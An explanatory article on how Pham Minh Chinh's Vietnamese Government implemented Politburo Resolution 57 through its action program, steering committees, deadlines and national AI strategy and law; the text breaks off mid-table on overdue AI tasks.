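# Pham Minh Chinh and the Vietnamese Government's action program for Politburo Resolution 57 on science, technology and digital transformation

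## From Party resolution to Government action program

Pham Minh Chinh was prime minister of Vietnam from April 2021 until the first half of 2026. He was still in office when he presented *Chương trình hành động thực hiện Nghị quyết Đại hội đại biểu* (2026), the program for carrying out the resolution of the Communist Party's Fourteenth Congress. By June 2026 the prime minister was Le Minh Hung, according to Việt Nam News' *Central Steering Committee for Foreign Affairs and International Integration established* (2026).

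Chinh's Government carried out Resolution 57 for more than a year, until he left office. This decision by the Party's Politburo made science, technology, innovation and digital transformation the country's top development priorities. The Government implemented it mainly through an action program, a long list of tasks for ministries and provinces, which it issued on 9 January 2025 as Resolution 03/NQ-CP and amended on 1 April 2025 by Resolution 71/NQ-CP. The letters after a resolution's number identify its issuer: NQ/TW for the Party's central bodies, NQ-CP for the Government, and QH15 for the fifteenth National Assembly, the legislature.

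### How a Party decision binds the Government

Vietnam has a single legal party, and Article 4 of the constitution makes it the leading force of the state and society. A resolution of the Politburo, the committee of fewer than twenty people at the top of the Party, is not a law and cannot by itself change a tax rate or release money from the budget. It still binds the Government because the people who run the Government are Party members subject to Party discipline, and the Party has its own organisation inside every ministry.

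In the closing part of Resolution 57, the Politburo (Bộ Chính trị, 2024) gave orders to Party groups within the state. It told the Party delegation in the National Assembly to direct the review of the laws, and the Party caucus in the Government to direct the writing of an action program. The caucus was made up of the Government's own leading members, so the same people received the order as Party members and carried it out as ministers.

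In January 2025 the Politburo set up a larger Government Party Committee, with 51 Party organisations under it. The prime minister also leads this committee. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le PM préside la cérémonie de publication de décisions* (2026) lists Hung as a member of the Politburo, secretary of the Government Party Committee and prime minister. Chinh had held the same three posts, so he helped to make the Party's policy and then answered to the Party for carrying it out. Below the Government Party Committee, the line of command runs through each ministry's Party committee. People's Army Newspaper's *Strengthened leadership stressed for effective rollout of congress resolution* reports that in December 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Chi Dung told these committees to directly lead and oversee the tasks in a different action program.

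The Politburo made results on science and digital transformation a criterion in the yearly assessment of state bodies and in the accompanying awards. It also required the head of each body to take charge in person.

Provinces then drew up their own action programs. The draft from the People's Committee of Hà Nam province (Ủy ban nhân dân tỉnh Hà Nam) follows the national text closely but lowers some targets. For example, the digital economy is to make up 25–30% of the province's output, compared with a national target of at least 30%.

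### Resolution 57

To Lam, the Party's General Secretary, signed Resolution 57 on 22 December 2024. In it, the Politburo said that progress was slow and that Vietnam remained far behind developed countries in scientific capacity and had not mastered any "strategic" or "core" technology. It also said that many officials and citizens had only a partial understanding of digital transformation, skilled people were scarce, digital infrastructure was weak, and the law was inadequate.

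The Politburo gave priority to fixing the last of these faults. It called institutions, meaning laws and the procedures under them, the precondition for everything else, and told lawmakers to drop the attitude of "không quản được thì cấm" (if you can't manage it, ban it). The resolution says companies should be able to try out new technology under state supervision, and should be exempt from liability if a trial causes economic loss for reasons outside their control. It also says the state should accept that research is risky and that results come late, and that research bodies should have more freedom over how they spend their grants. Finally, it calls for "special mechanisms" to buy technological secrets and to learn from and copy advanced foreign technology.

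The targets come with a date, 2030, and mostly with a number. These are the main ones outside artificial intelligence:

| Measure | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Spending on research and development | 2% of GDP, over 60% of it from non-state sources |
| State budget for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation | at least 3% of yearly spending, rising with need |
| Digital economy | at least 30% of GDP |
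| Share of growth from total factor productivity (output gains beyond those from added labour and capital) | above 55% |
| High-technology goods in exports | at least 50% by value |
| Companies that innovate | above 40% of all companies |
| Use of online public services | above 80% |
| Research and innovation staff | 12 per 10,000 people |
| Patent applications and grants | growth of 16–18% a year |
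| Digital competitiveness and e-government rankings | top 3 in Southeast Asia, top 50 in the world |

For 2045 the Politburo set fewer numbers, among them a digital economy of at least half of GDP.

The Government has much more control over some targets than others. It proposes the allocation of 3% of the budget, and the National Assembly votes on it. But if more than 60% of the money for the 2% of GDP target must come from outside the state, the state's share is less than 0.8% of GDP, and the rest depends on companies that no ministry can order to do research. The patent target is steep, since growth of 16–18% a year means roughly two and a half times as many after six years. To keep the human development index above 0.7, the country only has to avoid slipping back.

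In a single sentence of Resolution 57, the Politburo instructed the Government to draw up an action program, work with the National Assembly to turn the whole policy into law, provide enough resources, and "largely finish" in 2025. The sentence doesn't specify what had to be ready by then, though it can hardly mean the targets, which run to 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ) took the deadline to cover the legal framework. In its March report on digital transformation, *Báo cáo Chuyển đổi số quốc gia tháng 3 năm 2025* (2025), it warned that so many laws and rules still had to be written that the framework could not be largely complete in 2025 unless the responsible agencies put more resources into the work.

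Some of that legal work was already under way. In February 2025 the National Assembly passed Resolution 193/2025/QH15, which allowed special rules for science and digital projects on a trial basis. It also provided financial support for 5G networks, which the Politburo wanted to cover the whole country by 2030. The science ministry reported that the companies Viettel and VNPT then planned to build at least 20,000 5G base stations in 2025. For the Assembly's session in May, the ministry was preparing a new science law, a law on the digital technology industry, and revised laws on atomic energy and technical standards. The Ministry of Finance was to amend the budget law.

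### The January program

Resolution 03/NQ-CP came out 18 days after Resolution 57. VietnamPlus, in *Government action program to promote science, technology, national digital transformation*, counted two goals and seven groups of tasks. According to the State Bank of Vietnam's summary of the amended program, the goals are to put the views, targets and measures of Resolution 57 into law and practice, and to define specific tasks so that ministries and provinces can draw up their own plans and others can check on them.

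The seven groups take over the seven headings under which the Politburo had arranged its own instructions. One task from each gives an idea of the range:

1. **Awareness and leadership.** Ministries and provinces were to write rules that make their leaders accountable for work on science and digital transformation, according to VietnamPlus.
2. **Law.** The Government was to revise the 2013 Law on Science and Technology, a task that VietNamNet put first among the legal reforms.
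3. **Infrastructure.** Agencies were to prepare the legal basis for a Strategic Industrial Development Investment Fund, as a provincial newspaper reported in Báo Hải Dương's *Creating breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and digital transformation* (2025).
4. **Skilled people.** The state was to offer scholarships and tuition waivers to students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics.
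5. **State bodies.** The Government wanted a plan to give every citizen a digital identity, a device, digital skills and an account. The reporter Phạm Đông covered this in *Each citizen will have a digital identity, forming a digital citizen*.
6. **Business.** Companies were to get research centres for studying and applying digital technology from abroad.
7. **International cooperation.** Vietnam was to have a plan for taking an active part in international standards organisations.

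Most of these tasks first produce a document, such as a rule, a law, a plan or the legal basis for a fund, because the Politburo holds that law must come first. Such tasks are easy to set dates for, since a ministry knows roughly how long a draft takes, but meeting a deadline does not show that the document has changed anything. The program also contained policies with more direct effects. It made it easier to invest in international submarine cables for projects where Vietnamese companies are members or owners, and it offered public universities the best available terms on loans that the state passes on from foreign aid. These policies also needed new rules before anyone could use them.

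*Tổng hợp các nhiệm vụ chậm muộn theo văn bản đôn đốc* (2025), a table of overdue tasks, shows most clearly how a single task is set out. The Government Office (Văn phòng Chính phủ), which serves the prime minister and follows up on decisions, published it in November 2025. Each row lists the task, the document that assigned it, the lead body and the deadline. In one row, the task is to amend the laws on the state budget, state capital in enterprises, enterprises and tax administration. Resolution 71/NQ-CP assigned it, with the Ministry of Finance as lead body and a deadline of 31 May 2025.

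Other rows are much less clear about who is responsible. The lead body for a review of legal obstacles, due on 30 June 2025, is listed as "ministries and sectors", and the lead for a plan to put 5G and connected devices into industrial parks is "localities". When a task belongs to every ministry, an inspector can ask each one what it has done, but no single minister is responsible if the work is late. This is hard to reconcile with the program's first group of tasks, which was meant to make individual leaders accountable.

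### Why the Government amended it within three months

The science ministry sent the Government a draft amendment on 25 March 2025. The Government adopted it a week later as Resolution 71/NQ-CP, and the Government Office announced it on 8 April. The ministry listed four main changes in its March report.

The first was to correct the names of the agencies. At the start of March the Government had merged several ministries, including the Ministry of Information and Communications into the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Ministry of Planning and Investment into the Ministry of Finance. The program works by assigning tasks to named agencies, so it stops working when those agencies no longer exist.

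The second change was to the deadlines. Some of the January deadlines gave only a year, so an agency could leave the work until December without being late. The new version set a month for each, and the ministry also looked for places to cut about three months from the time allowed. At least one deadline had already passed when the Government issued Resolution 71/NQ-CP on 1 April 2025. The Government Office's table gives the Ministry of Finance until 31 March 2025 to carry out a task under that resolution, allowing state budget money to be used for shared national and regional digital platforms. Presumably someone carried the date over from an earlier draft.

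Agencies also had to report more often. The January program required reports every six months, but from April agencies had to report to the science ministry every quarter, by the 15th of the quarter's last month, and the ministry compiled the results for the Government. Resolution 57 called for a report every six months to the Politburo and to the Party's Central Steering Committee under the General Secretary. The Government was now collecting information twice as often as it had to report to the Party. This gave Chinh and the Government's own steering committee, set up in March under his chairmanship, a chance to notice delays before the Party did.

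Finally, the ministry compared Resolution 03/NQ-CP with Resolution 57 and added tasks to cover Politburo requests that the January program had left out. The program had been drafted in 18 days, which may explain the gaps.

By 26 March, 56 of 63 provinces and 16 of 22 ministries and central agencies had issued plans for carrying out the January program. Because of the amendment, the science ministry told them to review and adjust those plans once the new version came out. Many of them were merging their own departments at the same time.

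What exactly was new in April is harder to establish than the press coverage suggests. Phạm Đông, in *Strive for at least 25% of leaders with science and technology expertise*, led with the aim that at least a quarter of the leaders in each state body should have a background in science or technology. That aim was three months old: Báo Hải Dương had reported it on 10 January as part of Resolution 03/NQ-CP. Better candidates are four items that appear in the State Bank's summary of the April text and are missing from the press summaries of January:

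- a national brand for innovation
- a digital tool that measures online how far agencies have completed their digital transformation tasks
- trial "digital twins", or working computer models, of some of the largest cities
- "technology diplomacy" to attract resources from abroad

The summaries of both texts are selective, so one or two of these may have been in the January text. The measuring tool fits best with the other changes because it serves the same purpose as monthly deadlines and quarterly reports.

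The wording of the 25% aim changed as it passed from one body to another. The Politburo had asked for a "suitable" number of people with scientific training on Party committees. Chinh's Government applied the idea to the leadership of state bodies and set a figure of 25%, though it said only that it would "strive" for this, and the published summaries give no year for reaching it. The science ministry left the figure out of its own plan in February. Báo Trà Vinh (2025), another provincial newspaper, reported that the ministry would strive for a "suitable proportion" of such people among its leaders.

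### Targets and tasks

A *target* is a result the country is to reach by a certain date, such as research spending of 2% of GDP by 2030. A *task* is work assigned to a named body with a deadline, such as the Ministry of Finance's draft amendments to the budget law by 31 May 2025. Vietnamese officials often report on both together, and confusing them makes the record look better or worse than it is.

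Tasks and targets require different evidence. Judging a task means checking whether the draft was submitted or the fund set up, and when. Targets have to be measured with statistics, some of which appear a year or more after the period they describe. Responsibility is also easier to assign for a task. The Ministry of Finance can fairly be blamed for a late draft, but if research spending reaches only 1.5% of GDP in 2030, the cause might be a bad tax law, a recession, or foreign manufacturers choosing to keep their laboratories at home.

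The link between the tasks and the targets is a guess, though often a reasonable one. Tax relief for research should lead companies to do more of it. But the Ministry of Finance could complete every task on its list and research spending could still fall short of the 2% target, because the relief was too small or because few Vietnamese firms had any research to expand. The digital economy might also reach 30% of GDP through online shopping and electronics exports, even with half the tasks overdue.

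Some items fall in between. The program calls for at least five projects by 2030 in fields such as semiconductors and smart cities, under the National Innovation Center. This has a number and a distant date, like a target, but the state itself sets up the projects. The 3% budget share is similar, since the Government can largely meet it by proposing the money.

In February 2025, the science ministry divided its share of the program into 14 targets and seven groups of tasks, according to Báo Trà Vinh. The tasks were things the ministry could do itself, such as finishing a law or drawing up a list of strategic technologies. The targets included research spending at 2% of GDP and high-technology goods at half of all exports. The ministry accepted responsibility for meeting these two targets, although the results depend mostly on other people.

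## The steering committee that Chinh headed

As prime minister, Chinh created the Government Steering Committee on 13 March 2025 by Decision 598/QD-TTg to coordinate the action program across ministries. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's March report, he formed it by merging the National Committee on Digital Transformation, the Government's steering committee on administrative reform, and the prime minister's task force on Project 06, the scheme for using population data and electronic identity in public services.

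Phuong Hoa and Thủy Diệu (2021), in *PM becomes Chairman of National Committee on Digital Transformation*, reported that Chinh became chair of the digital transformation committee in September 2021. In February 2023 he chaired a joint session of the committee and the Project 06 task force, which To Lam, then minister of public security, attended as the task force's leader, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2023). By 2025 To Lam was General Secretary, and Chinh's new committee worked under one that To Lam headed.

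### What the committee could do

Chinh's eight deputies were four deputy prime ministers and the ministers of defence, public security, science and home affairs. Nguyen Hoa Binh, the permanent deputy prime minister, was the standing deputy. Other ministers and heads of agencies were ordinary members.

The merger put the three bodies under one committee but kept them largely separate. Each became a subcommittee under its own minister: public security for Project 06, science for science and digital transformation, and home affairs for administrative reform. According to VnExpress, each minister approved the subcommittee's members and working rules and used the ministry's seal for its business. Funding came from the three ministries' budgets.

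VnExpress reported that the committee was to carry out studies, make proposals, give opinions and help the Government and the prime minister direct and coordinate the work. VietnamPlus' *Government steering committee set up to drive Vietnam’s sci-tech, innovation development* adds that it was to speed up and inspect programs involving more than one ministry. Neither account mentions a power to issue regulations, release money or discipline officials. Chinh could already give ministers orders as prime minister. In practice, the committee let him gather the ministers, with the provinces joining by video, and make them account for their work.

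By late September 2025, Chinh had issued 19 urgent telegrams, nine directives and 24 notices of conclusions to carry out Resolution 57, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2025). The committee had met three times by then.

All the members served part-time. The Ministry of Science and Technology, as the standing agency, drafted the work plan and prepared the meetings. This was awkward because it had to chase ministries of equal rank while some of its own work was late. Ministries and provinces also had to set up matching committees. By 26 March, 43 of 63 provinces had done so, but only nine of 22 ministries and central agencies. The ministries of public security and home affairs, whose ministers each led a subcommittee, were not among the nine, though Decision 598 was then less than two weeks old.

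### The Party's committee above it

The Central Steering Committee has almost the same name as the Government's committee, but it belongs to the Party. The Party set out its functions and powers in Decision 230-QD/TW of 10 January 2025, which the Dong Thap provincial Party committee cites in its *Quy định về chức năng, nhiệm vụ, quyền hạn* (Tỉnh ủy Đồng Tháp, 2025). The Central Steering Committee first met on 20 January, with To Lam in charge, eight weeks before the Government's committee.

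The Party's committee also had a wider reach. A prime minister cannot give orders to the courts, for example, but the committee's Plan 02 for building key databases included a database of court judgments run by the Supreme People's Court.

Orders followed a regular procedure. To Lam drew conclusions at a meeting, the Party Central Office, as the standing agency of the Party's committee, issued them as a numbered notice, and the Government then assigned each point to a ministry. The clearest example of this last step is Ban Chỉ đạo của Chính phủ's *Danh mục nhiệm vụ, sản phẩm và tiến độ thực hiện* (2026), dated 29 July 2026, after Chinh had left. In it, the Government Steering Committee took two notices and a plan from the Party's committee and gave every item a lead body, supporting bodies, a product and a date. A point about updating courses for strategic technologies became a task for the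 Ministry of Education and Training, due on 30 September. Ministries and provinces had to report their need for computers and software before 30 July, the day after the document's date.

The same sequence occurred in Chinh's last weeks as head of the committee. On 20 March 2026 the Party Central Office sent out To Lam's conclusions on strategic technologies (reproduced in Viện kiểm sát nhân dân tối cao, 2026). The state had listed 11 groups of these technologies and 35 products and had chosen six products to start on at once, but To Lam found the work still "lúng túng" (fumbling). Eight days later Chinh told his committee to roll out a development program for strategic technologies.

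Reports normally went up through the science ministry and the Government, but the Party's committee could also ask for them directly. On 15 October 2025 it asked for plans to carry out its latest instructions, which were to reach the Party Central Office before 18 October. The Government Office (Văn phòng Chính phủ) still listed this request as late on 7 November. The Party Central Office also kept a list of overdue tasks (Văn phòng Trung ương Đảng, 2025). Chinh's committee was therefore not the only body with information about delays, and the advantage it gained from quarterly reporting in April was probably small by the autumn.

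As head of the committee, Chinh mostly carried out policy. The Politburo, where he was one voice among several, set the main goals, and To Lam's committee kept adding to them. Chinh could decide the deadlines, which ministry would lead, and the practical measures. This still gave him considerable influence, because Resolution 57 is vague about how to reach most of its targets. It is harder to tell which measures were his idea. He often acknowledged when he was repeating an instruction from To Lam, but a measure he announced without mentioning To Lam could as easily have come from a ministry's draft as from Chinh himself.

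### The meetings of 2025

The first meeting, on 18 March, was mainly about urgency. According to VietnamPlus' *PM orders translation of Resolution No.57 into reality with tangible results*, Chinh wanted the resolution to lead to tangible products and admitted that some tasks were already behind schedule. VietnamPlus reported no new deadline.

On 17 May he told the committee that new technology had to go together with simpler procedures, and that officials had to end the "ask-give" mechanism, under which citizens and companies petition officials for permissions as if for favours. He summed up his demand as "think genuinely, act genuinely, achieve real results" (Hanoi Portal, *Vietnamese Gov't pushes for digitalization*, 2025). Simpler procedures mattered because putting a bad procedure online leaves citizens with the same number of papers to produce. The Government was also merging provinces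 and preparing to abolish the district level of local government at the time, so it had to redesign many procedures anyway.

Chinh's orders became much more specific on 20 July. VietnamPlus' *Science-technology must drive political apparatus efficiency, fuel economic growth* reports that he tied the work to that year's economic growth target of 8.3–8.5%. Ministries were to build 116 national and sectoral databases. They were also to cut the time and cost of administrative procedures by at least 30% within 2025, along with 30% of business conditions, the requirements a company must meet to operate in certain trades. Chinh wanted to attract at least 100 top experts, and he ordered a working group to help Vietnamese companies find and buy foreign technology firms. That order went somewhat beyond Resolution 57, in which the Politburo had spoken of buying technological secrets, and it shows that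 Chinh had some room to choose how to carry out the resolution.

By the fourth meeting, on 24 September, the databases were the first priority. Chinh told every ministry and province to complete its own by the fourth quarter of 2025. He asked for data that were correct, complete, "clean", "live" and shared from central government down to the communes. He also wanted 80% of administrative procedures to run entirely online within the year. In February, by the science ministry's count, citizens and companies had completed only 40% of applications that way, down from almost 46% in December. The 80% and 40% figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

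Chinh was unusually direct about the causes of delay at this meeting. According to the State Bank's account, the first cause he named was the attention and leadership of the heads of agencies and provinces. He also complained that the assignment of tasks did not meet the "six clears": clear people, work, time, responsibility, authority and product. His own Government's action program had the same fault in places. Many agencies had not applied for the money to do their work.

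His remedy was a tool to measure the results of ministries and provinces in real time. He wanted it finished in September, which left six days. The action program already called for a similar tool. Five months later, according to Vietnam Economic News' *Prime Minister* (2026), Chinh again assigned officials to develop a real-time index to track the tasks. Either nobody had finished the first tool or it was inadequate.

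At its fifth meeting, on 15 November, the committee took stock of progress before the year-end review. The People's Army Newspaper (2025) reported that in his opening remarks Chinh asked for candid assessments backed by data and for the root causes of slow progress. He also wanted proposals for spending the allotted money faster and for reusing data so that citizens would not have to submit the same papers twice. Agencies had to reach their remaining milestones by the end of the year.

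### The meetings of 2026

Chinh also headed a separate National Steering Committee on Data. The World and Vietnam Report's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh chairs first meeting of National Steering Committee* (2026) covered its first meeting, which he chaired on 12 January 2026. The Government Steering Committee held its first meeting of the year on 25 February.

For a year the committee had mostly pressed ministries to finish drafts, plans and systems on time. Chinh now wanted to judge results by concrete products and by the satisfaction of citizens and businesses. Việt Nam News' *Science and technology a foundation for growth, says PM* (2026) reports that he spoke of a gap between completing tasks and having a real effect, and asked officials to move from doing more to "doing the right things effectively and thoroughly".

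Chinh still set tasks and deadlines. In *Prime Minister requests clarification of responsibilities for overdue tasks*, Phạm (2026) reported that Chinh wanted specific bodies to answer for work left over from the previous meeting. The science ministry had until the end of February, three days away, to issue guidance on the year's plans. By June, the Ministry of Finance was to help set up rules for valuing data and charging for its use.

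The September order on databases had not worked. The People's Army Newspaper (2026) reported from the February meeting that 45 databases had yet to connect to the National Data Center and that four key ones were still incomplete. Progress remained slow after Chinh left. The committee's July 2026 plan covers 116 databases, the same number Chinh had ordered a year earlier, with 12 from the Party's Plan 02 and 104 from a Government resolution. Of these, 75 were sending data to the centre and 41 were not.

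Chinh began the last of the seven meetings, on 28 March 2026, by asking the delegates to explain why tasks that the committee had assigned were overdue. There were 77 of them, according to VietnamPlus' *PM urges breakthrough push for double-digit growth in science, technology* (2026). He then required ministries and provinces to keep their progress up to date on a central monitoring system and to report before the 25th of each month, according to the People's Army Newspaper (2026). They had reported quarterly since April 2025.

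More frequent reports can reveal delays sooner, but they do little about the causes, which Chinh said included a lack of staff, money and cooperation between ministries. He seems to have recognised this, since he also asked the science ministry to propose task forces on data, shared platforms, equipment, staffing and funding. The target for cutting the time and cost of administrative procedures also rose, to 50%, and the Ministry of Justice now leads that work.

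### Le Minh Hung takes over

Le Minh Hung, the new prime minister, became head of the Government Steering Committee under Decision 730/QD-TTg of 24 April 2026, less than four weeks after Chinh's last meeting. Index.vn (2026) reported the decision's number and date, and the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) also reported the appointment.

Hung left the committee's functions much as they were. It still advised, coordinated and inspected, and it oversaw the action program. The main change was that the Ministry of Public Security replaced the science ministry as the standing agency, which ran the committee from day to day. One of the security ministry's deputy ministers, Nguyen Van Long, took charge of a new support team that was to monitor tasks and find bottlenecks. The ministry already led Project 06, was responsible for the National Data Center and had the most control over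 the state's data, and it now also compiled the reports on everyone else's progress.

Like Chinh, Hung called for monthly briefings and progress reports, according to Index.vn (2026). The committee held its third meeting of the year in May, and its conclusions, dated 12 May, gave priority to strategic and core technologies, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026).

The larger change came on 30 July 2026, when the Politburo issued Decision 208-QD/TW on the membership of the Central Steering Committee. To Lam, by then both General Secretary and state president, signed it and handed the chair to Hung. The Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026) lists 31 names, including the chief justice, the prosecutor general and a vice chairman of the National Assembly. Luong Tam Quang, the minister of public security,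 is the standing deputy head.

Chinh headed only the Government's committee and took instructions from a Party committee under the General Secretary. Hung now heads both, so he can decide in the Party committee what the Government's committee must do, and he answers to the Politburo for the result.

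## Targets and tasks on artificial intelligence

The Politburo set two targets for artificial intelligence in Resolution 57, for 2030. The resolution's text, *Đột phá phát triển khoa học, công nghệ, đổi mới sáng tạo* (Communist Party of Vietnam, 2024), calls for Vietnam to be among the three leading countries of Southeast Asia in AI research and development, and to master some strategic and digital technologies "từng bước" (step by step). AI comes first in the list of examples of these technologies, which also includes the internet of things, cloud computing, semiconductors and quantum technology.

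The second target would be hard for Vietnam to miss, because the Politburo asked for mastery of "some" technologies and did not define mastery. The country could do well in the internet of things and poorly in AI and still comply. Without a definition, state media tend to cite company figures. People's Army Newspaper's *Resolution 57 Vietnam advances domestic AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the telecoms group VNPT has developed more than 100 specialised AI models, which have handled over two billion requests and served about 40 million users. These figures measure use, and a company could reach them with models adapted from foreign ones and running on foreign chips.

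### Which ranking counts

The Politburo named no index for the top-three target, although that target looks more precise. In the same sentence, it set goals for digital competitiveness and e-government, which have established international rankings. The choice of index matters a good deal because Singapore will take one of the three places on almost any measure, leaving Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam to compete for the other two.

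The ambition was slightly higher than in the 2021 AI strategy. The National Academy of Public Administration's *National strategy for research, development and application of Artificial Intelligence to 2030*, an English version of that strategy, set the goal of placing Vietnam in a group of four leading countries. State media have since overstated the newer target. VietnamPlus' *AI offers breakthrough opportunities for businesses* says Resolution 57 aims to put Vietnam in the world's top 50 in AI development, but the Politburo's top-50 goal was for digital competitiveness and e-government.

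Officials and state media have cited three rankings, and none of them measures AI research and development alone.

Vietnam ranked 45th of 195 countries and territories in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index from the British think tank Oxford Insights, up six places from 2024, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam Resolution 57 tech strategy drives innovation breakthroughs* (2026). In the 2024 edition it was fifth in Southeast Asia with 61.42 points, behind Singapore (84.25), Malaysia (71.4), Thailand (66.17) and Indonesia (65.85), as Databoks' *Singapore the most AI ready East Asian nation* shows. In 2025 it was fourth or fifth, because sources disagree about the Philippines. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) puts the Philippines at 49th, while other figures place it above Vietnam. Context.ph also reports that Oxford Insights changed what it measures between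 the two editions, so part of Vietnam's rise may come from the new method. The index assesses governments, and a government can be well prepared to use AI even if its country does little AI research.

The Global AI Index of the British newspaper The Observer comes closer to measuring the Politburo's target. VietNamNet reports that Vietnam ranked 40th of 93 countries in 2025, up 18 places. Taiwan News describes the index as 108 indicators grouped under implementation, innovation and investment, with research and development under innovation. A country's research and development score would be a fair test of the target, but VietNamNet quotes the overall rank, which mixes research with things like infrastructure and government strategy.

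The third ranking is also called the Global AI Index. In *Viet Nam makes remarkable stride on Global AI Index* (2025), Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology celebrated the country's sixth place out of 40, but this index comes from WIN, a network of market research firms, and measures what the public thinks of AI. According to The Star's *Vietnam among world's Top 10 countries in AI awareness, readiness* (2025), the Vietnamese part of the survey covered 900 people in four large cities between December 2024 and January 2025. Vietnam came third for trust in AI and 17th for use. The result is not relevant to the research target, and the interviews took place too early to show any effect of Resolution 57.

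Investment is another rough indicator. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* puts Singapore's share of the region's venture capital for AI from 2015 to 2024 at 80%, or $12.7 billion, with Indonesia next at $1.6 billion. That leaves roughly $1.6 billion for all the other countries, so Vietnam could be third by this measure and still be far behind Singapore. A place in the region's top three by 2030 is within reach on several of these measures, partly because it doesn't require catching up with the leader.

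### AI in the action program

The Government's action program had four main items on AI. The first was to invest in several universities and advanced training centres specialising in AI and other strategic technologies, the State Bank of Vietnam reported. This closely follows an instruction in Resolution 57, in which the Politburo also asked for special terms on citizenship, housing and income to attract leading experts.

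The second item was at least five National Innovation Center projects. AI is one of the eligible fields, but no field has a minimum number of projects, so five smart-city projects would seem to be enough.

The other two appear in VietnamPlus' account of the January text. The Government was to strengthen the legal framework so that AI could spread faster, while keeping it in line with state management. Agencies were also to use AI to analyse disasters, respond to climate change, protect the environment, support national security and give early warnings of potential risks, such as floods.

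The Party tracked AI work more specifically. *Tổng hợp các nhiệm vụ có thời hạn hoàn thành đến 31/12/2025* (2025), a list of tasks due by the end of that year, includes 18 on AI, of which 15 were under way and three overdue on 7 November. These included tasks that the Party's committee had added after the Government wrote its program. In October 2025, for example, the committee asked three ministries to list technical standards for AI and five other fields by the end of November.

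AI ranks first in the prime minister's official list of strategic technologies, Decision 1131/QD-TTg, according to People's Army Newspaper. The listing matters mainly for funding. In Resolution 57, the Politburo reserved at least 15% of the state's recurrent science spending for research on strategic technologies and named AI as a priority for the planned Strategic Industrial Development Investment Fund. The ministries of finance and of industry and trade had until 30 September 2025 to propose the fund, but the Government Office still listed the proposal as overdue in November.

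### The new national strategy

The Government of Vietnam's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025) is a draft decision to amend the 2021 AI strategy, with a signature block for Chinh. It has no exact date, but it cites the amended action program of April 2025 and gives ministries and provinces until 30 July to issue their own AI plans, so it dates from the months between.

There was no index for AI research, so the action program instead calls for Vietnam to rank in the top three in Southeast Asia and the top 50 in the world for AI readiness in government. This made the target measurable, but it no longer covers research.

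Much of the draft is about bringing AI to everyone. Every official would have a virtual assistant, every school would use AI in teaching and management, and AI would help monitor the health of the whole population. The state would also build three high-performance computing centres for training and running AI models, with at least 20,000 graphics processors between them. Funding would come from existing sources, with AI receiving about 5% of the national science and technology development fund, 20% of the technology innovation fund and 30% of the high-technology venture fund.

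In September 2025 the minister of science and technology, Nguyen Manh Hung, said that Vietnam would have an updated strategy and an AI law by the end of the year, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam set to pass AI law and updated strategy by year end*. The law met that deadline, but the strategy came eight months late, after Chinh had left office. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the strategy on 28 August 2026 as Decision 1671/QD-TTg, as the State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á* (2026) reports.

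*Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (Kim Loan, 2026) and *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030* (VNA, 2026) give the main figures in the final version. The table compares some of them with those in the draft.

| Goal for 2030 | 2025 draft | August 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Southeast Asia | top three in government AI readiness | top three in AI research and development |
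| Top-level AI staff | 1,000 leading experts | 10,000 highly qualified professionals |
| Business use | 1 million companies | 60% of businesses |
| Officials | all use virtual assistants | all use AI at work every week |
| Computing | three state centres, at least 20,000 graphics processors | AI data centres and a national platform to coordinate computing capacity |
| Vietnamese AI brands | 10 | at least 10 |

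The final strategy returned to the Politburo's wording on research and development, which brought back the problem of how to measure the result. The Government plans to develop indicators for AI transformation in ministries, sectors and provinces and for the country as a whole. These may show whether Vietnam is improving, but ranking it within the region would also require figures for its neighbours.

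Some of the new targets are ambitious. The Government expects total investment in AI to reach 1–1.5% of GDP a year, compared with a 2030 target of 2% for all research and development. The two figures overlap only in part, since AI investment includes things like data centres. The Government also wants the AI economy to make up about 6% of GDP and AI exports to reach $5 billion. The strategy must be reviewed at least every three years, according to LuatVietnam's *In 2026, the National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. The first review would fall by August 2029, early enough to change a target before its deadline.

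### The AI Law

The Ministry of Science and Technology drafted the Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, while Chinh was prime minister. The law took effect on 1 March 2026.

The action program had called for a better legal framework for AI, which is broader than a separate law. *Tổng hợp các nhiệm vụ có thời hạn hoàn thành đến 31/12/2025* reproduces a passage from the Party's notice of 22 January 2025, in which the Central Steering Committee picked out five laws from the Government's program for the Assembly to pass that year. None was an AI law, which suggests that a separate law was not an early priority. The AI law therefore completed one of the program's tasks, but the Government probably decided on a separate law later.

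People's Army Newspaper describes a law that largely promotes AI. The law sets principles for developing, testing and applying the technology, offers incentives for research, and covers data and computing infrastructure. It also allows "sandboxes", the supervised trials that the Politburo had wanted for new technology in general.

The law also sets duties linked to risk, seen most clearly in the online portal that the science ministry launched to implement it in August 2026, five months after the law took effect. According to VNA, developers and others can use the portal to submit risk classifications, register AI systems, apply for controlled testing and report serious incidents. The ministry can also publish assessment results and violations there.

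Problems with funding for the law emerged sooner. Doan Yen (2026) reported in March, in *National Artificial Intelligence Development Fund to be established*, that the Government's plan for the law, Decision 367/QD-TTg, assigned the science ministry to set up a national AI fund in 2026–2027. By June, the ministry had proposed that the Government reconsider the fund. Ho Quoc Dung agreed and told the ministry to study how existing funds could do this work, according to Lao Dong's *Do not establish new artificial intelligence funds, take advantage of existing funds*. This approach was close to the financing in the 2025 draft strategy.

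### Three overdue tasks

The Party's list counts three overdue AI tasks without marking them. They are most likely these three from the Government Office's table of the same date:

| Task | Lead ministry | Assigned by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for high-performance computing and national data centres for AI | Science and Technology | Party notice, 30 September 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
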